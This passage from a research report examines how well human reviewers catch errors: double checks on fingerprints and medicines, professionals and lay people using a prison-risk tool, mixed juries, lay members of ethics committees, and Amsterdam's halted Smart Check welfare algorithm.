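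Some of the same examiners judged the prints again months later and avoided repeating 69.9 per cent of their own misses. Most of the benefit of blind verification might therefore come from a fresh look at the prints, while using a different person might add about 11 percentage points. According to the study, part of that addition reflects skill, because a small number of examiners made a disproportionate share of the mistakes and a colleague chosen at random was likely to be better than the examiner who had made one.

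The study offers little support for saving time by verifying only the comparisons that examiners find hard. Examiners' ratings of difficulty did not predict well which misses they would repeat, and the repeated misses were not concentrated on a few pairs of prints. A disagreement also only starts a further review, which can still reach the wrong answer, as arbitration sometimes does in breast screening. These figures cover missed matches, not wrong matches, which are more likely to put an innocent person in jail.

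There is less evidence on verification by someone who knows the first result, but it is discouraging. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* describes an examiner who wrongly reported a match in a proficiency test. The examiner explained that a qualified colleague had verified the conclusion "independently, but not blinded", and had agreed without further discussion. The paper calls this kind of verification "worse than ineffective", because it makes one person's opinion look like the opinion of two people.

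Its main evidence comes from a European study of firearms casework, the only one to have tested verification in that field. The odds that the second examiner would disagree were five times higher if they didn't know the first examiner's conclusion. The difference was greater when the first examiner had higher professional status. The correct answer is often unknown in real casework, so the extra disagreements might include cases where the first examiner was right. But they suggest that when second examiners knew the first conclusion, many of their agreements came from knowing it.

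### Medicines that two nurses check

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before one of them gives it to a patient. In an independent check, each nurse verifies details such as the drug and dose without hearing the other's answer. In a "primed" check, one nurse first shares information with the other, for instance by naming the drug and asking for confirmation.

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies, of which only three were of good quality. One of these, from a Finnish hospital, found that the odds of an error were 56 per cent lower when nurses double-checked. Another found no statistically significant benefit, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the double-checking policy. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients.

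The randomised trials looked more favourable to double-checking but had serious flaws. In an Australian trial with 129,234 doses, the error rate was 2.12 per 1,000 with double checks and 2.98 with single checks. However, the trial relied partly on staff to report their own errors, and error rates fell in every ward as it went on. In a trial of insulin injections, the error counts came from anonymous self-reports in the double-check group and from patients' records in the single-check group. This difference would have favoured double-checking even if it had no effect.

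In a simulated trial, researchers planted errors for nurses to find. A third of the double-checking pairs noticed a wrong dose, compared with 9 per cent in the single-check group. All the pairs noticed a wrong drug, compared with 54 per cent in the single-check group. But the two groups handled different medicines, and the researchers saw junior nurses fail to correct mistakes by senior ones.

Only three of the 13 studies reported whether checks were independent, so the weak results could mean either that double-checking doesn't work or that nurses rarely did it properly. To find out which, researchers at the Sydney children's hospital watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in 2016. The hospital's policy explained why independence mattered and set out the steps in a flow chart.

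| What nurses did when the policy required an independent double check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent double check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed double check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

Nurses almost always double-checked with a colleague, but the two almost never checked independently. The observers counted 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without, counting any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error. These rates show no sign of a benefit, but so few doses went without a check that the comparison could have missed a moderate one. Only 36 checks were independent, too few to analyse whether independent checks work.

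A second nurse seemed to help when the policy let staff decide whether to double-check. Nurses double-checked 416 of 1,577 such doses, and observers counted 29 errors per 100 double-checked doses, compared with 37 per 100 for the rest. Nearly all of these checks were also primed. Less experienced nurses asked for them more often, perhaps because they were unsure of something specific, so the colleague knew what to look at. But nurses were also more likely to ask when they weren't multitasking, which might have reduced errors even without a second check.

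### Too little time to check properly

Each check at the Sydney hospital took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes. Across the hospital, that came to about 133 hours of nurses' time a day, at a cost of about A$2.7 million a year. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the main reasons staff skip these checks. It also warns that a completed record doesn't prove that anyone checked independently.

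Staff who are short of time may skip the parts of a check that take the most thought. In one children's hospital that Koyama and colleagues reviewed, nurses followed the double-checking policy at least 90 per cent of the time for 11 of 15 steps, but only 30 per cent of the time for calculating the dose. Repeating the calculation is also the step most likely to reveal an arithmetic mistake, because the second nurse can't do it just by looking at the syringe.

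Even a check that looks careful can miss an error. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* recorded 29 mistakes that nurses could have caught at the double check before giving the medicine, but they caught none. In 14 cases, the nurses had checked the step that was wrong without noticing the mistake.

### When each checker relies on the other

Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency to feel less responsible for a task when others share it. A nurse preparing a dose may take less care because a colleague will check it, while the colleague assumes that the first nurse prepared it carefully. Koyama and colleagues cite diffusion of responsibility, habit and deference to senior staff as explanations for weak double checks. Diffusion of responsibility can also lead to the social loafing seen in the experiments on monitoring machines.

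A trial published in March 2026, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, compared the two methods among nurses. In 41 simulated sessions, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals prepared medicines containing planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes with an independent second check. They caught 66.3 per cent of errors alone and 77.7 per cent with the second check. If two nurses had each caught 66.3 per cent independently, they would have caught about 89 per cent between them, so the actual gain was about half what full independence would have produced.

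The average combines very different results for experienced and newer nurses. With a second check, experienced nurses' detection rate rose from 63.2 to 82.5 per cent. For nurses with less than five years' experience, it fell from 73.0 to 67.0 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. These newer nurses also performed 26 per cent better when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. They seem to have been less careful when they knew somebody else would check afterwards.

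Scott Sagan, whose calculation about larger teams Cymek and colleagues cite, has argued that extra people can make a system less safe. His article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* responded to calls for more guards at US nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Guards with more colleagues may each be less vigilant. Any additional guard could also help thieves from the inside. And an organisation that feels better protected may take risks it would otherwise avoid.

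Something similar could happen with review panels. An examiner might pass on a doubtful face match because a colleague will look at it, or an agency might accept less accurate software because people check its output. In Woodruff's case, the investigating officer may also have trusted a lead with three approvals more than one examiner's opinion.

The nurse trial only partly supports Sagan's argument. The newer nurses were no better with a second check and might have been slightly worse, but the experienced ones improved considerably despite the temptation to rely on each other. The design of a check can also limit that temptation, as individual feedback did in the monitoring experiments. A ward could have the second nurse calculate and enter the dose before seeing the first nurse's figure. This would make the check independent and record what each nurse found, whereas a signature on a chart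 shows only that the second nurse was there.

Independent double checks take time, and a hospital can't do them for every dose without hiring more staff or neglecting other work. In response to the review by Koyama and colleagues, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US safety organisation, defended these checks, provided that hospitals use them selectively. Selective use seems the better policy. The Sydney hospital was spending 133 hours a day on checks that were almost never independent, and it could use the same hours for fewer but more thorough checks of its most dangerous medicines.

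## Comparisons of panels with different members

In the trial of medicine checks, a second nurse helped experienced nurses but not newer ones, although both groups followed the same procedure. To measure the effect of membership, researchers have to change the people and keep the task the same. A Catalan study did this with professionals and lay people who saw a machine's predictions. Research on the social make-up of panels comes mostly from studies of juries, which judge cases themselves rather than review a machine's output.

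### Professionals and lay people with a prison-risk tool

Catalonia's Justice Department has used RisCanvi since 2010 to estimate, among other things, the risk that a prisoner will commit another violent crime after release. Staff rate each prisoner on 43 items, usually every six months, using records and interviews. An algorithm turns the ratings into a risk level, and a team of professionals then makes the decision. In *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (2024), Portela, Castillo and colleagues tested how different people use such a prediction. For the study, they replaced RisCanvi's formula, whose weights experts had set by hand, with a slightly more accurate statistical model.

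The studies involved 609 people. Of these, 541 were residents of Catalonia who signed up through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. The rest were 25 students or professionals in data science, 4 criminology students, and 39 professionals recruited through the Justice Department. Everyone worked alone on the same 11 cases. They read 23 items about each prisoner, such as any history of violence, and estimated the risk of reoffending within two years. Most participants then saw the model's estimate and could revise their own.

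The researchers measured accuracy with the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who returned to prison received a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen person who didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Some participants gave and saw risks as percentages, and others as scores out of 10.

| Participants who saw the model's estimate | Number | Percentage: first answer | Percentage: revised | Score: first answer | Score: revised |
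|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people, second round | 129 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Lay people, third round | 131 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Data science students | 14 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Data science professionals | 11 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Criminology students | 4 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Justice professionals, first group | 25 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
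| Justice professionals, second group | 14 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

Portela and colleagues conclude that people with relevant training outperformed lay people, but the justice professionals did so only in some of their revised answers. Their first answers scored between 0.55 and 0.64, whereas the 34 lay people in the same two rounds who never saw the model's estimate scored 0.65. The researchers suggest that people who expect advice put less effort into their first answer. This may explain the professionals' lower first scores, and would also explain why lay people who were about to see the estimate gave worse first answers than those who weren't.

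The professionals improved much more when the advice came as a percentage, but this doesn't show that they caught the model's errors. The model alone scored 0.75 on these cases, so anyone could have matched it by copying its estimates. To do better, a person had to reject some of the bad estimates while accepting the good ones. The first group of professionals reached 0.77, which is 0.02 above the model. Only 3 of the 11 prisoners had reoffended, so there were 24 possible pairings of a reoffender with a non-reoffender. A lead of 0.02 is about half of one pairing per person.

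The researchers in this study could score participants' answers against known outcomes. But they built the cases by mixing details from similar prisoners to protect privacy, so the correct answers are less reliable than a real person's record would be. Participants also gave probabilities, not verdicts, and the study reports no catch rate.

### Who departed from the tool

In Catalonia, domain experts revised their answers in 37 per cent of cases after seeing the model's estimate, compared with 26 per cent for lay people and 13 per cent for data scientists. This may be partly because the experts' first answers tended to be further from the model's, so they had more to revise. Some experts also thought they were using the RisCanvi they knew from their jobs, although they had been told it was a different algorithm.

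Most of the experts wanted to keep the final decision. When the researchers asked how much automation they would accept, 48 per cent chose a system that suggests one answer and lets the expert substitute another, and 38 per cent chose one that offers several options and leaves the decision to the expert. People can therefore want the right to overrule a tool and still move towards its answer more often than other people do.

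It would be hard to pick good reviewers by their confidence, numeracy or decision-making style. Lay people were slightly more confident in their answers than the trained participants. Neither scores on a short numeracy test nor people's usual decision-making style predicted accuracy. An organisation choosing members would learn more by testing candidates on closed cases with known answers.

### Questioning what goes into the score

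The clearest difference between the groups emerged in focus groups after the experiment, attended by three data scientists, four criminology students and six Justice Department professionals. Unlike the domain experts, the data scientists generally took the description of each prisoner as given. The professionals objected that items answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" could not represent a prisoner's real situation, and that the experiment gave them no chance to explore or dispute the ratings.

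The professionals also said that when a high rating on one item would push a prisoner's total above what they think the person deserves, they sometimes "compensate" with a lower rating on another. One added that some colleagues rate more punitively and others more protectively. A score produced this way partly reflects the opinion of the person who filled in the form, so if that person reviews the score, their agreement is very weak evidence that it is right. Most of the professionals wanted teams to review the ratings, and thought that a group of experienced evaluators should use RisCanvi and check one another's work.

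The professionals considered a risk above 30 per cent high, while some data scientists didn't consider even 50 per cent high. Members of a panel containing both could agree on a prisoner's risk and still disagree about what to do, so they would need to decide what counts as high risk before they see any cases.

### When expertise helps

The evidence from medicine is more favourable to experts. When large majorities of specialist radiologists contradicted the AI about children's fractures, they were usually right. But wrong suggestions about mammograms misled even experienced radiologists.

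Expertise probably helps most when the answer is already in the evidence and people can learn to see it. For example, a fracture is present on the X-ray, and radiologists often find out later whether they were right. But whether a prisoner will commit a violent crime in the next two years depends partly on things that haven't happened yet, such as whether he finds work. Portela and colleagues note that earlier studies of risk tools without algorithms found average AUCs between 0.65 and 0.78. If nobody can predict much better than that, even a panel of experts who know prisons well won't correct many of a tool's wrong predictions.

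Experts can also help by finding evidence that the tool lacks, as the Allegheny County staff did when they looked up families' correct records. The professionals in the Catalan experiment could not do this because they saw only the 23 items, which were also nearly all that the model used. The experiment tested only their forecasting, so it probably understates what they would add to a panel that can make inquiries.

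### Three ways a new member can change a panel

The usual argument for socially mixed panels is that different people know different things. In *Peters v. Kiff*, a 1972 US Supreme Court case about excluding people from juries by race, Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that exclusion deprives a jury of "a perspective on human events". New members can bring new information, but they can also change how the existing members behave, for instance by making them prepare more carefully. They can also change the votes without anyone learning anything.

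Sommers (2006), in *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making*, measured all three. He assembled 29 six-person mock juries in Michigan, mostly from people on jury duty at a county courthouse. Fourteen juries were all white, and 15 had four white members and two Black members. The juries watched a half-hour video summary of the trial of a Black man for sexual assault. The prosecution relied on hair and semen that were consistent with the defendant's but not definite matches. Each juror voted privately, and then the jury had an hour to reach a unanimous verdict.

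Mixed juries deliberated for 51 minutes on average and all-white juries for 38. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07), though it became statistically significant once Sommers controlled for how evenly each jury was split at the start. He also had coders compare what jurors said with a list of 46 facts from the video. The last two columns below, calculated roughly from his averages, divide each difference into the part that comes from replacing two white jurors with Black jurors and the part that comes from the other four white jurors acting differently on mixed juries.

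| | All-white juries | Mixed juries | Due to the two Black jurors | Due to the four white jurors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case facts raised | 25.9 | 30.5 | +0.8 | +3.8 |
| Inaccurate statements | 7.3 | 4.1 | −1.2 | −1.9 |
| Race-related topics raised | 2.1 | 3.8 | +0.9 | +0.8 |
| Guilty votes before discussion | 50.5% | 30.7% | −8 points | −12 points |

Mixed juries raised more facts than all-white juries, but new information from Black jurors explains little of the increase. White jurors raised more facts, and made fewer mistakes about them, when they served in mixed juries. Black jurors' most distinctive contributions were about race, such as whether witnesses are reliable when they identify someone of another race. White jurors also reacted differently to the subject of race in mixed juries. Racism came up in five all-white juries, and somebody objected to discussing it each time ("Don't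 go there", one juror said). It came up in nine mixed juries, and somebody objected in two.

Sommers suspects that the white jurors wanted to avoid prejudice and so paid closer attention to the trial. He couldn't test this, and he accepts that they may simply have wanted the approval of the people in the room. Either way, these jurors expected to justify themselves to people who might disagree, and they seem to have worked harder, which is the opposite of social loafing.

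### Fewer mistakes, but no better at correcting them

The coders could tell whether the jurors' factual statements were true by checking them against the video. Mixed juries were clearly more accurate on this measure, leaving an average of 1.4 mistakes uncorrected, compared with about 2.4 in all-white juries.

In Sommers's study, both kinds of jury left about a third of their mistakes uncorrected. Mixed juries ended up with fewer uncorrected mistakes because they made fewer to begin with, not because they were better at noticing them. A review panel's main job is to correct errors that software has already made. Sommers's result is therefore good evidence that a mixed panel will describe a case more accurately, but much weaker evidence that it will catch a larger share of the software's errors.

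The experiment had no independent way to establish whether the defendant was guilty, so the lower share of guilty votes in mixed juries might have been an improvement or a mistake. Sommers also produced a similar shift by a much simpler method. Before the trial, half of the juries answered questions about racism in the legal system and their own possible biases, and the other half answered neutral questions. The questions about racism reduced guilty votes from 47 to 34 per cent, but had no reliable effect on how many facts jurors raised or got wrong.

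These results come from 29 juries and one trial. The coders didn't know what Sommers expected to find, but they could see who was on each jury.

### From private opinions to group decisions

The difference in private votes hardly affected the verdicts. Eight of the 15 mixed juries acquitted the defendant and seven reached no verdict. Among the 14 all-white juries, nine acquitted, four reached no verdict and one convicted. Most jurors had leaned towards acquittal from the beginning, so the juries' composition could make little difference.

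A much larger experiment, by Christopher Karpowitz and colleagues, had the same difficulty. They randomly assigned 2,694 citizens to 449 mock juries. Their main result was that the number of people of colour on a jury affected members' private decisions but had much less effect on the group's decision. Kim, Yang and Kim (2024) reran the analysis and confirmed this result in *A Comment on "The Effects of Racial Diversity in Citizen Decision-Making Bodies"*. In a post for the *Journal of Politics* blog, *Is diversifying groups enough for minority views to shape decisions?*, the original researchers say that changing members' minds may not easily change the group's decision.

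The effect on private opinions also depends on how researchers measure a jury's racial makeup. Kim and colleagues found no significant effect on how punitive individual jurors were after deliberating when they compared juries by whether they had any Black members, instead of by the number of people of colour. Juries with two or more Black members were less punitive in their first verdicts than juries with one or none, but the difference shrank by the second round.

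An organisation that changes its panel's membership should record each member's view before and after discussion, as well as the outcome. If private views change but outcomes don't, the obstacle may be the rule for combining members' views or how the chair runs meetings, and recruiting more people won't remove it.

### Florida's jury pools

*The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2012) found that verdicts changed with jury membership in felony trials in Florida between 2000 and 2010. The researchers couldn't simply compare juries of different races, because lawyers help decide who sits and may choose differently in cases they expect to win. They instead used the pool of people from which each jury was drawn. The pool's make-up varied from day to day, largely by chance, so defendants who faced an all-white pool should have been much like those who didn't.

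Juries drawn from all-white pools convicted Black defendants 16 percentage points more often than white defendants. The gap disappeared when the pool included at least one Black person, who may or may not have served on the jury. The makeup of the pool can also change whom the lawyers reject, and so which white jurors serve.

The disappearance of the gap in conviction rates between Black and white defendants is strong evidence that membership affects real decisions. It doesn't show that juries caught errors, because a trial record contains the verdict but no separate proof of guilt. The gap can close because juries convict fewer innocent Black defendants, acquit more guilty ones, or convict more white defendants, and conviction rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

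The gap is still a good reason to object to all-white pools. Two people with equally strong cases should not face different chances of prison because of who turned up for jury duty. For a review panel, however, treating groups equally and catching most errors are separate goals. A panel could overturn a benefits system's decisions equally often for every ethnic group and still miss most of the system's errors in each group.

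Anwar and colleagues can't tell whether the difference in verdicts came from new information, changed behaviour or different votes, because nobody recorded the deliberations. Sommers's experiment makes it plausible that white jurors acted differently on racially mixed juries, but a Black juror could also have prevented a conviction just by voting against it.

### Larger panels or different members

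Sommers used six jurors instead of twelve, mainly because the court could provide only a limited number of people. He defends this choice by citing Kerr and MacCoun (1985) and says that earlier research had found few differences in how juries of six and twelve work. He acknowledges that smaller juries are less representative, but this didn't matter in his experiment because he chose the mix of jurors himself.

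Smaller random panels are less likely to include members of minority groups. If one person in ten in the population belongs to a particular group, a randomly drawn panel of six will include nobody from that group 53 per cent of the time (0.9⁶), and a panel of twelve 28 per cent of the time. Sommers wanted two Black jurors on each mixed jury because research on conformity suggests that a lone dissenter is likely to stay quiet or give in. A random panel of six would include at least two people from the group only 11 per cent of the time, and a panel of twelve 34 per cent, so an organisation that needs particular people on a panel has to appoint them.

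Extra members also add working time. Six people who deliberate for 51 minutes use about five hours on one case, and twelve would use about ten. In the earlier calculations, expanding a majority panel from three members to five caught only a few more errors. When two similar reviewers could each overturn the decision alone, replacing one with someone who had different knowledge caught many more errors and took no extra time.

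Mixed panels also have disadvantages. The mixed juries took about twelve minutes longer, which for six people is over an hour of extra work per case. Earlier research that Sommers reviews found that diversity in general can cause conflict and lower morale. Diversity is most likely to harm a group's performance when the task is simple, when the task has one right answer, or when diversity also makes members unequal in ability. Comparing two face images is a fairly good example of a task with one right answer, so a unit should probably choose the two people who score best on a face-matching test, whatever their background, and look for variety among those who investigate the lead afterwards.

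### Which seat for which error

In a factual error, the software has the wrong person or a false record, as when the Allegheny tool recorded zeros for families with a history. Spotting these errors seldom requires special training, but it does require access to better information. The panel needs a member who can open the original records and call people. It also needs to hear from the person affected, who often knows immediately what is wrong, as Alvi Choudhury did.

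A technical error is a fault in how the system works, such as a miscalculated score or a model applied to people unlike those it was built for. Reviewers can rarely spot one from a single case. A data scientist is therefore more useful in system review, where there are hundreds of outputs to compare, than as a permanent member of a case panel. The Catalan data scientists accepted the case descriptions that the professionals questioned, so a technical member is a poor substitute for someone who knows how staff fill in the form. A case panel could call on a technical specialist when other members think that a score makes no sense.

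Software makes a legal error when it applies a test that the law doesn't allow or omits one that the law requires. None of these studies compared panels with and without a lawyer, so the case for including one rests on reasoning alone, though the reasoning is fairly good. People can't notice that a rule is missing if they have never heard of it. A lawyer who does notice can show the others the text of the law, so this is the kind of objection that a panel is least likely to drop during discussion.

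Contextual errors are harder to detect, because every item in the file may be accurate and the conclusion still wrong. A prisoner may have a poor record of responding to treatment because the prison offered him none that suited him. A domain expert can recognise some of these errors, as the Catalan professionals did when they said that three possible answers could not describe a prisoner's life. Recognising others takes experience that professionals may lack. The race-related topics that Black jurors raised are the closest thing to direct evidence that a community representative can supply that experience. Appointing two such members would be safer than appointing one, though Sommers did not test the difference.

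This matching of members to errors is mostly inference, because no study here varied a panel's membership and counted which of a machine's errors it caught. An organisation could test it by giving planted errors of each kind to panels with and without a given member.

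## Community representatives on ethics committees and public-sector panels

Research ethics committees have for decades reserved seats for outsiders, so they offer the longest record of what community representatives do on a panel. These committees, called institutional review boards in the United States, decide whether researchers may carry out studies on people. Although they review researchers' plans rather than a machine's output, a member with no scientific training is in much the same position as a benefit recipient would be on a panel about an algorithm, because most of the other members know the technical material better.

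### Who has to be in the room

US federal rules require each research ethics committee to include at least one member whose main concerns are non-scientific, and at least one who has no tie to the institution, personally or through immediate family. The National Institutes of Health, the US medical research agency, decided that one person can meet both requirements, so even a large committee may have only one outsider. Klitzman (2012), in *Institutional Review Board Community Members*, points out that the rules don't specify how to choose the outsiders or what they should do. When a committee reviews research on prisoners, it must also have someone to represent them.

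The outside member doesn't always have to attend. According to Relias Media's *IRBs improve recruitment of community members*, a committee has a quorum as long as a non-scientist is present, and that person could be an employee of the institution.

Ethics committees in the UK's National Health Service have up to 18 members, a third of them lay, according to *Ethics review, reflective equilibrium and reflexivity*. A full committee therefore has six lay members. The National Academies report that two US advisory bodies have recommended that members of the public make up at least a quarter of each committee, which would mean at least five on a committee of 18. The World Health Organization doesn't seem to set a number, but its guidance calls for enough lay members to influence discussions and decisions. *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)*, which cites this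 guidance, found that the committee it studied had left out lay people.

### What community members do in meetings

*The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards* (Lidz, Simon and colleagues, 2012) examined what these members contribute. The researchers recorded 17 meetings at large US medical research centres, counted how much each person spoke, and interviewed 15 community members and 152 other members and staff.

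Ethics committees usually assign each study to one member as its main reviewer, and often to a second or third. Community members were seldom main reviewers, and they told researchers they felt hesitant about the role. As second or third reviewers, they participated less than other members in the same position. But when the committee hadn't assigned them the study, they participated markedly more in the discussion.

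Community members may hold back when they have to account for a whole study, much of which they can't judge, and speak more freely when they can choose the points they understand. If so, a review panel might learn more by asking a benefit recipient which parts of a decision look wrong than by making them responsible for the whole file. Alternatively, committees may have assigned them simpler studies, which gave everyone less to discuss.

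When community members spoke about a study they hadn't been assigned, they focused more than others on the consent form, which tells people what taking part would involve. This fits how they described their job in *Nonscientist IRB Members at the NIH*, which surveyed 28 non-scientists. Of the 89 per cent who replied, nearly three quarters considered reviewing the consent form their main duty. One committee chair told Klitzman that doctors are poor judges of these forms because they know what all the words mean and find it hard to imagine reading one with a sixth-grade education. His committee gives extra weight to community members' opinions and postpones a study if the form isn't clear. His account is the most direct evidence in the interviews that lay members affect what a committee does.

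Community representatives can end up with a narrow role. Bruce Gordon, who chairs an ethics committee in Nebraska, says in *Nurture input from community members* that they "tend to get shunted into things they're going to be 'good' at", such as the consent form. For an automated decision, the closest equivalent is the letter explaining why someone's benefit has stopped. A benefit recipient could probably tell whether other recipients would understand it. But a decision can be wrong even if the letter is clear, so a representative who only reviewed letters would not directly affect the share of wrong decisions the panel catches.

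In recordings of meetings, community members assigned as reviewers were more likely than others to raise confidentiality. In an earlier survey that Klitzman cites, however, unaffiliated members were less likely than doctors and nurses to list confidentiality and privacy among their concerns. The recordings seem more useful because what people raise in a meeting is better evidence of what they contribute than what they list in a survey.

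### Who gets the seat

Klitzman interviewed 46 people at 34 US institutions between 2007 and 2009. Most chaired or administered ethics committees, and only one of the seven ordinary members he recruited was a non-scientist. His study therefore mainly describes how chairs and administrators see community members.

Many interviewees weren't sure which community these members were supposed to represent. The members they described included a medical malpractice lawyer, a law professor and a retired director of research. Another had previously been the committee's administrator and now managed the office of a research company whose studies that committee reviewed. Committees often recruited by word of mouth, which tends to bring in people the existing members already know.

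In a survey by Sengupta and Lo that Klitzman cites, 72 per cent of the 32 non-scientific or unaffiliated members held advanced degrees. That weakens the case for relying on such members to judge whether consent forms are easy to understand. A lawyer may notice an ambiguous sentence but can't easily tell whether someone who left school at twelve would follow it.

Lidz and colleagues concluded that community members provided a non-scientific view of a study more than they represented the community. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) reports similar findings from 38 studies in many countries. Lay members tended to see themselves as laypeople, not as advocates for particular groups, and relied heavily on the scientists for everything except the consent form. These committees therefore have fewer true community representatives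 than the title "community member" suggests.

One study in the review compared lay committee members with members of community advisory boards, separate groups that advise on research from the community's point of view. The lay committee members saw themselves as lacking expertise, while the advisory board members saw themselves as experts on their own communities. The two groups may have attracted different kinds of people, but the comparison suggests that a panel should tell a benefit recipient what it wants them to contribute, instead of defining the seat only as a place for a non-specialist.

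Belonging to a community doesn't guarantee knowledge of it. One interviewee described a US committee that made assumptions about the expertise of its American Indian adviser and relied on that person, who turned out to know little about doing research with Native communities.

### Do they change decisions?

A few of Klitzman's interviewees described occasions when community members' input was very important, but an interview study can't show how often this happens. Lidz and colleagues measured how much community members took part, but a member can speak often without changing anything.

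The clearest example comes from a committee writing clinical guidelines, also without an automated system. *Enhancing patient and public contribution in health outcome selection* describes a patient, called Richard in the study, who was mostly silent in meetings and doubted that he had much influence. When the health professionals disagreed over whether their evidence review should cover "self-management strategies", the chair asked Richard. He spoke in favour and described their benefits for patients, which helped the committee settle the question.

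Like the students in the hidden-profile experiments who each held a missing fact, Richard had relevant knowledge all along, but he shared it only when the chair asked. His opinion also counted for more because the professionals disagreed. If they had all been against him, he would have had to challenge everyone in the room. In Sengupta and Lo's survey, 88 per cent of members had at least occasionally felt intimidated or disrespected by the scientists. Even a woman who had administered ethics committees for years told Klitzman, "sometimes I think my questions are stupid".

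None of this research measures how community members affect the catch rate. Of the 38 studies in the review by Tumilty and colleagues, 19 were surveys and 13 were interview studies, which mostly record what people say about committees. Tumilty and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence on what mix of members makes a committee most effective. Measuring this would be difficult, because nobody can check a decision about a research plan the way they can check a mammogram reading against a cancer that appears later. If an approved study harms no one, the committee may have judged it well or been lucky.

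### Amsterdam's welfare council and Smart Check

In Amsterdam, a council that included benefit recipients reviewed a welfare algorithm called Smart Check while the city was still developing it. When someone applies for social assistance, a caseworker reads the application and can send it to investigators, who may request bank records and sometimes visit the applicant's home unannounced. According to a city official, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city tried to improve on this with Smart Check, which it began designing in 2019.

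Smart Check was meant to eventually replace the caseworker who chose which applications to investigate. It gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and whether they had received benefits before. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations and hoped it would flag fewer people while finding errors in a greater share of their applications. During the pilot, an enforcement employee checked each of its labels, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register.

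The city had reason to be careful. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

That autumn, city staff presented Smart Check to the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and representatives of interest groups. The council could advise the city, asked or not, but couldn't block a project. According to the city's account on Openresearch.amsterdam, staff explained the algorithm's purpose, its data, the factors it considered and their analysis of its bias, then answered questions. In March 2022, after further meetings, the council advised the city to stop. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved Smart Check.

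| The council's objection | What the city did | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Treating age and some other characteristics as signs of risk is discriminatory | Removed age and other potentially discriminatory variables | Tests and the pilot still showed bias against some groups |
| Processing so much personal data is disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications are fraudulent | Took more care to show that it used data responsibly, but continued | The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications |
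| The city uses algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control | Listed Smart Check in a public register in spring 2023, and told elected city councillors about it only in the month set for the pilot's launch | Councillors received a detailed briefing after the pilot and agreed to end the project in April 2024 |

Some arithmetic supports the objection about proportionality. Suppose 3 per cent of applicants are committing fraud, or 30 in every 1,000. A check that wrongly flagged only 5 per cent of the other 970 would flag about 49 honest people, more than the total number of fraudsters. Smart Check also looked for serious mistakes that weren't fraud, so its ratio of correct to wrong flags may have been better than in this example.

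The first test results, in May 2022, supported the council's fear of discrimination. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and it wrongly flagged men more often than women. The developers adjusted the training data until Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were equally likely to be wrongly flagged, but in the 2023 pilot the model was biased against Dutch nationals and women instead.

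The city reported that Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method in the pilot and produced fewer false positives, but that the city's analysis of bias was inconclusive. But the journalists who investigated the pilot for Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and *Trouw* found that Smart Check flagged more people than intended and was no better than a caseworker at choosing whom to investigate. Their account seems more reliable because they had obtained several versions of the model and data on how it evaluated real applicants. The city and the journalists agree that the city couldn't rule out discrimination. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the project for that reason in November 2023.

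### What the council caught

The Participation Council reviewed the system rather than individual cases, so it has no catch rate. It identified a questionable variable, and it warned of discrimination before the first test results came in. But it couldn't have known which groups the model would treat unfairly. Finding that out took data and people who could analyse them, which is a good reason for system panels to include both community representatives and data analysts.

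It's hard to say how much the council's advice influenced the final decision. The alderman stopped the project 20 months after the council had recommended doing so. By then he had the results of a pilot and a similar recommendation from Hans de Zwart, a researcher who had been advising the city. The city says citizen participation "played a crucial role" in the development phase, and participation did change the model. Yet the city set aside the council's main recommendation and ran the pilot. It later estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The Participation Council was discontinued as of 2024.

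Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thinks the council would never have supported Smart Check because there was "too much emotion" among its members about the benefits system. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, says they "distrusted it from the start". If the council would have opposed any fraud algorithm, its opposition alone is weak evidence that this one was worse than others. But anyone could still judge the council's reasons separately, by checking how rare fraud was and whether the model used applicants' year of birth.

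The developers also tested the city's caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. When the city ended Smart Check, it went back to a process that its own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision".

If the council had held a veto in March 2022, the city would have saved money and an experimental algorithm would not have scored nearly 1,600 applicants. But the city might never have learned about its caseworkers' bias. Van der Vliet said the council had always considered the existing system discriminatory. A council with a veto could use it better by asking for figures on the current process before voting, since rejecting the software means keeping that process.

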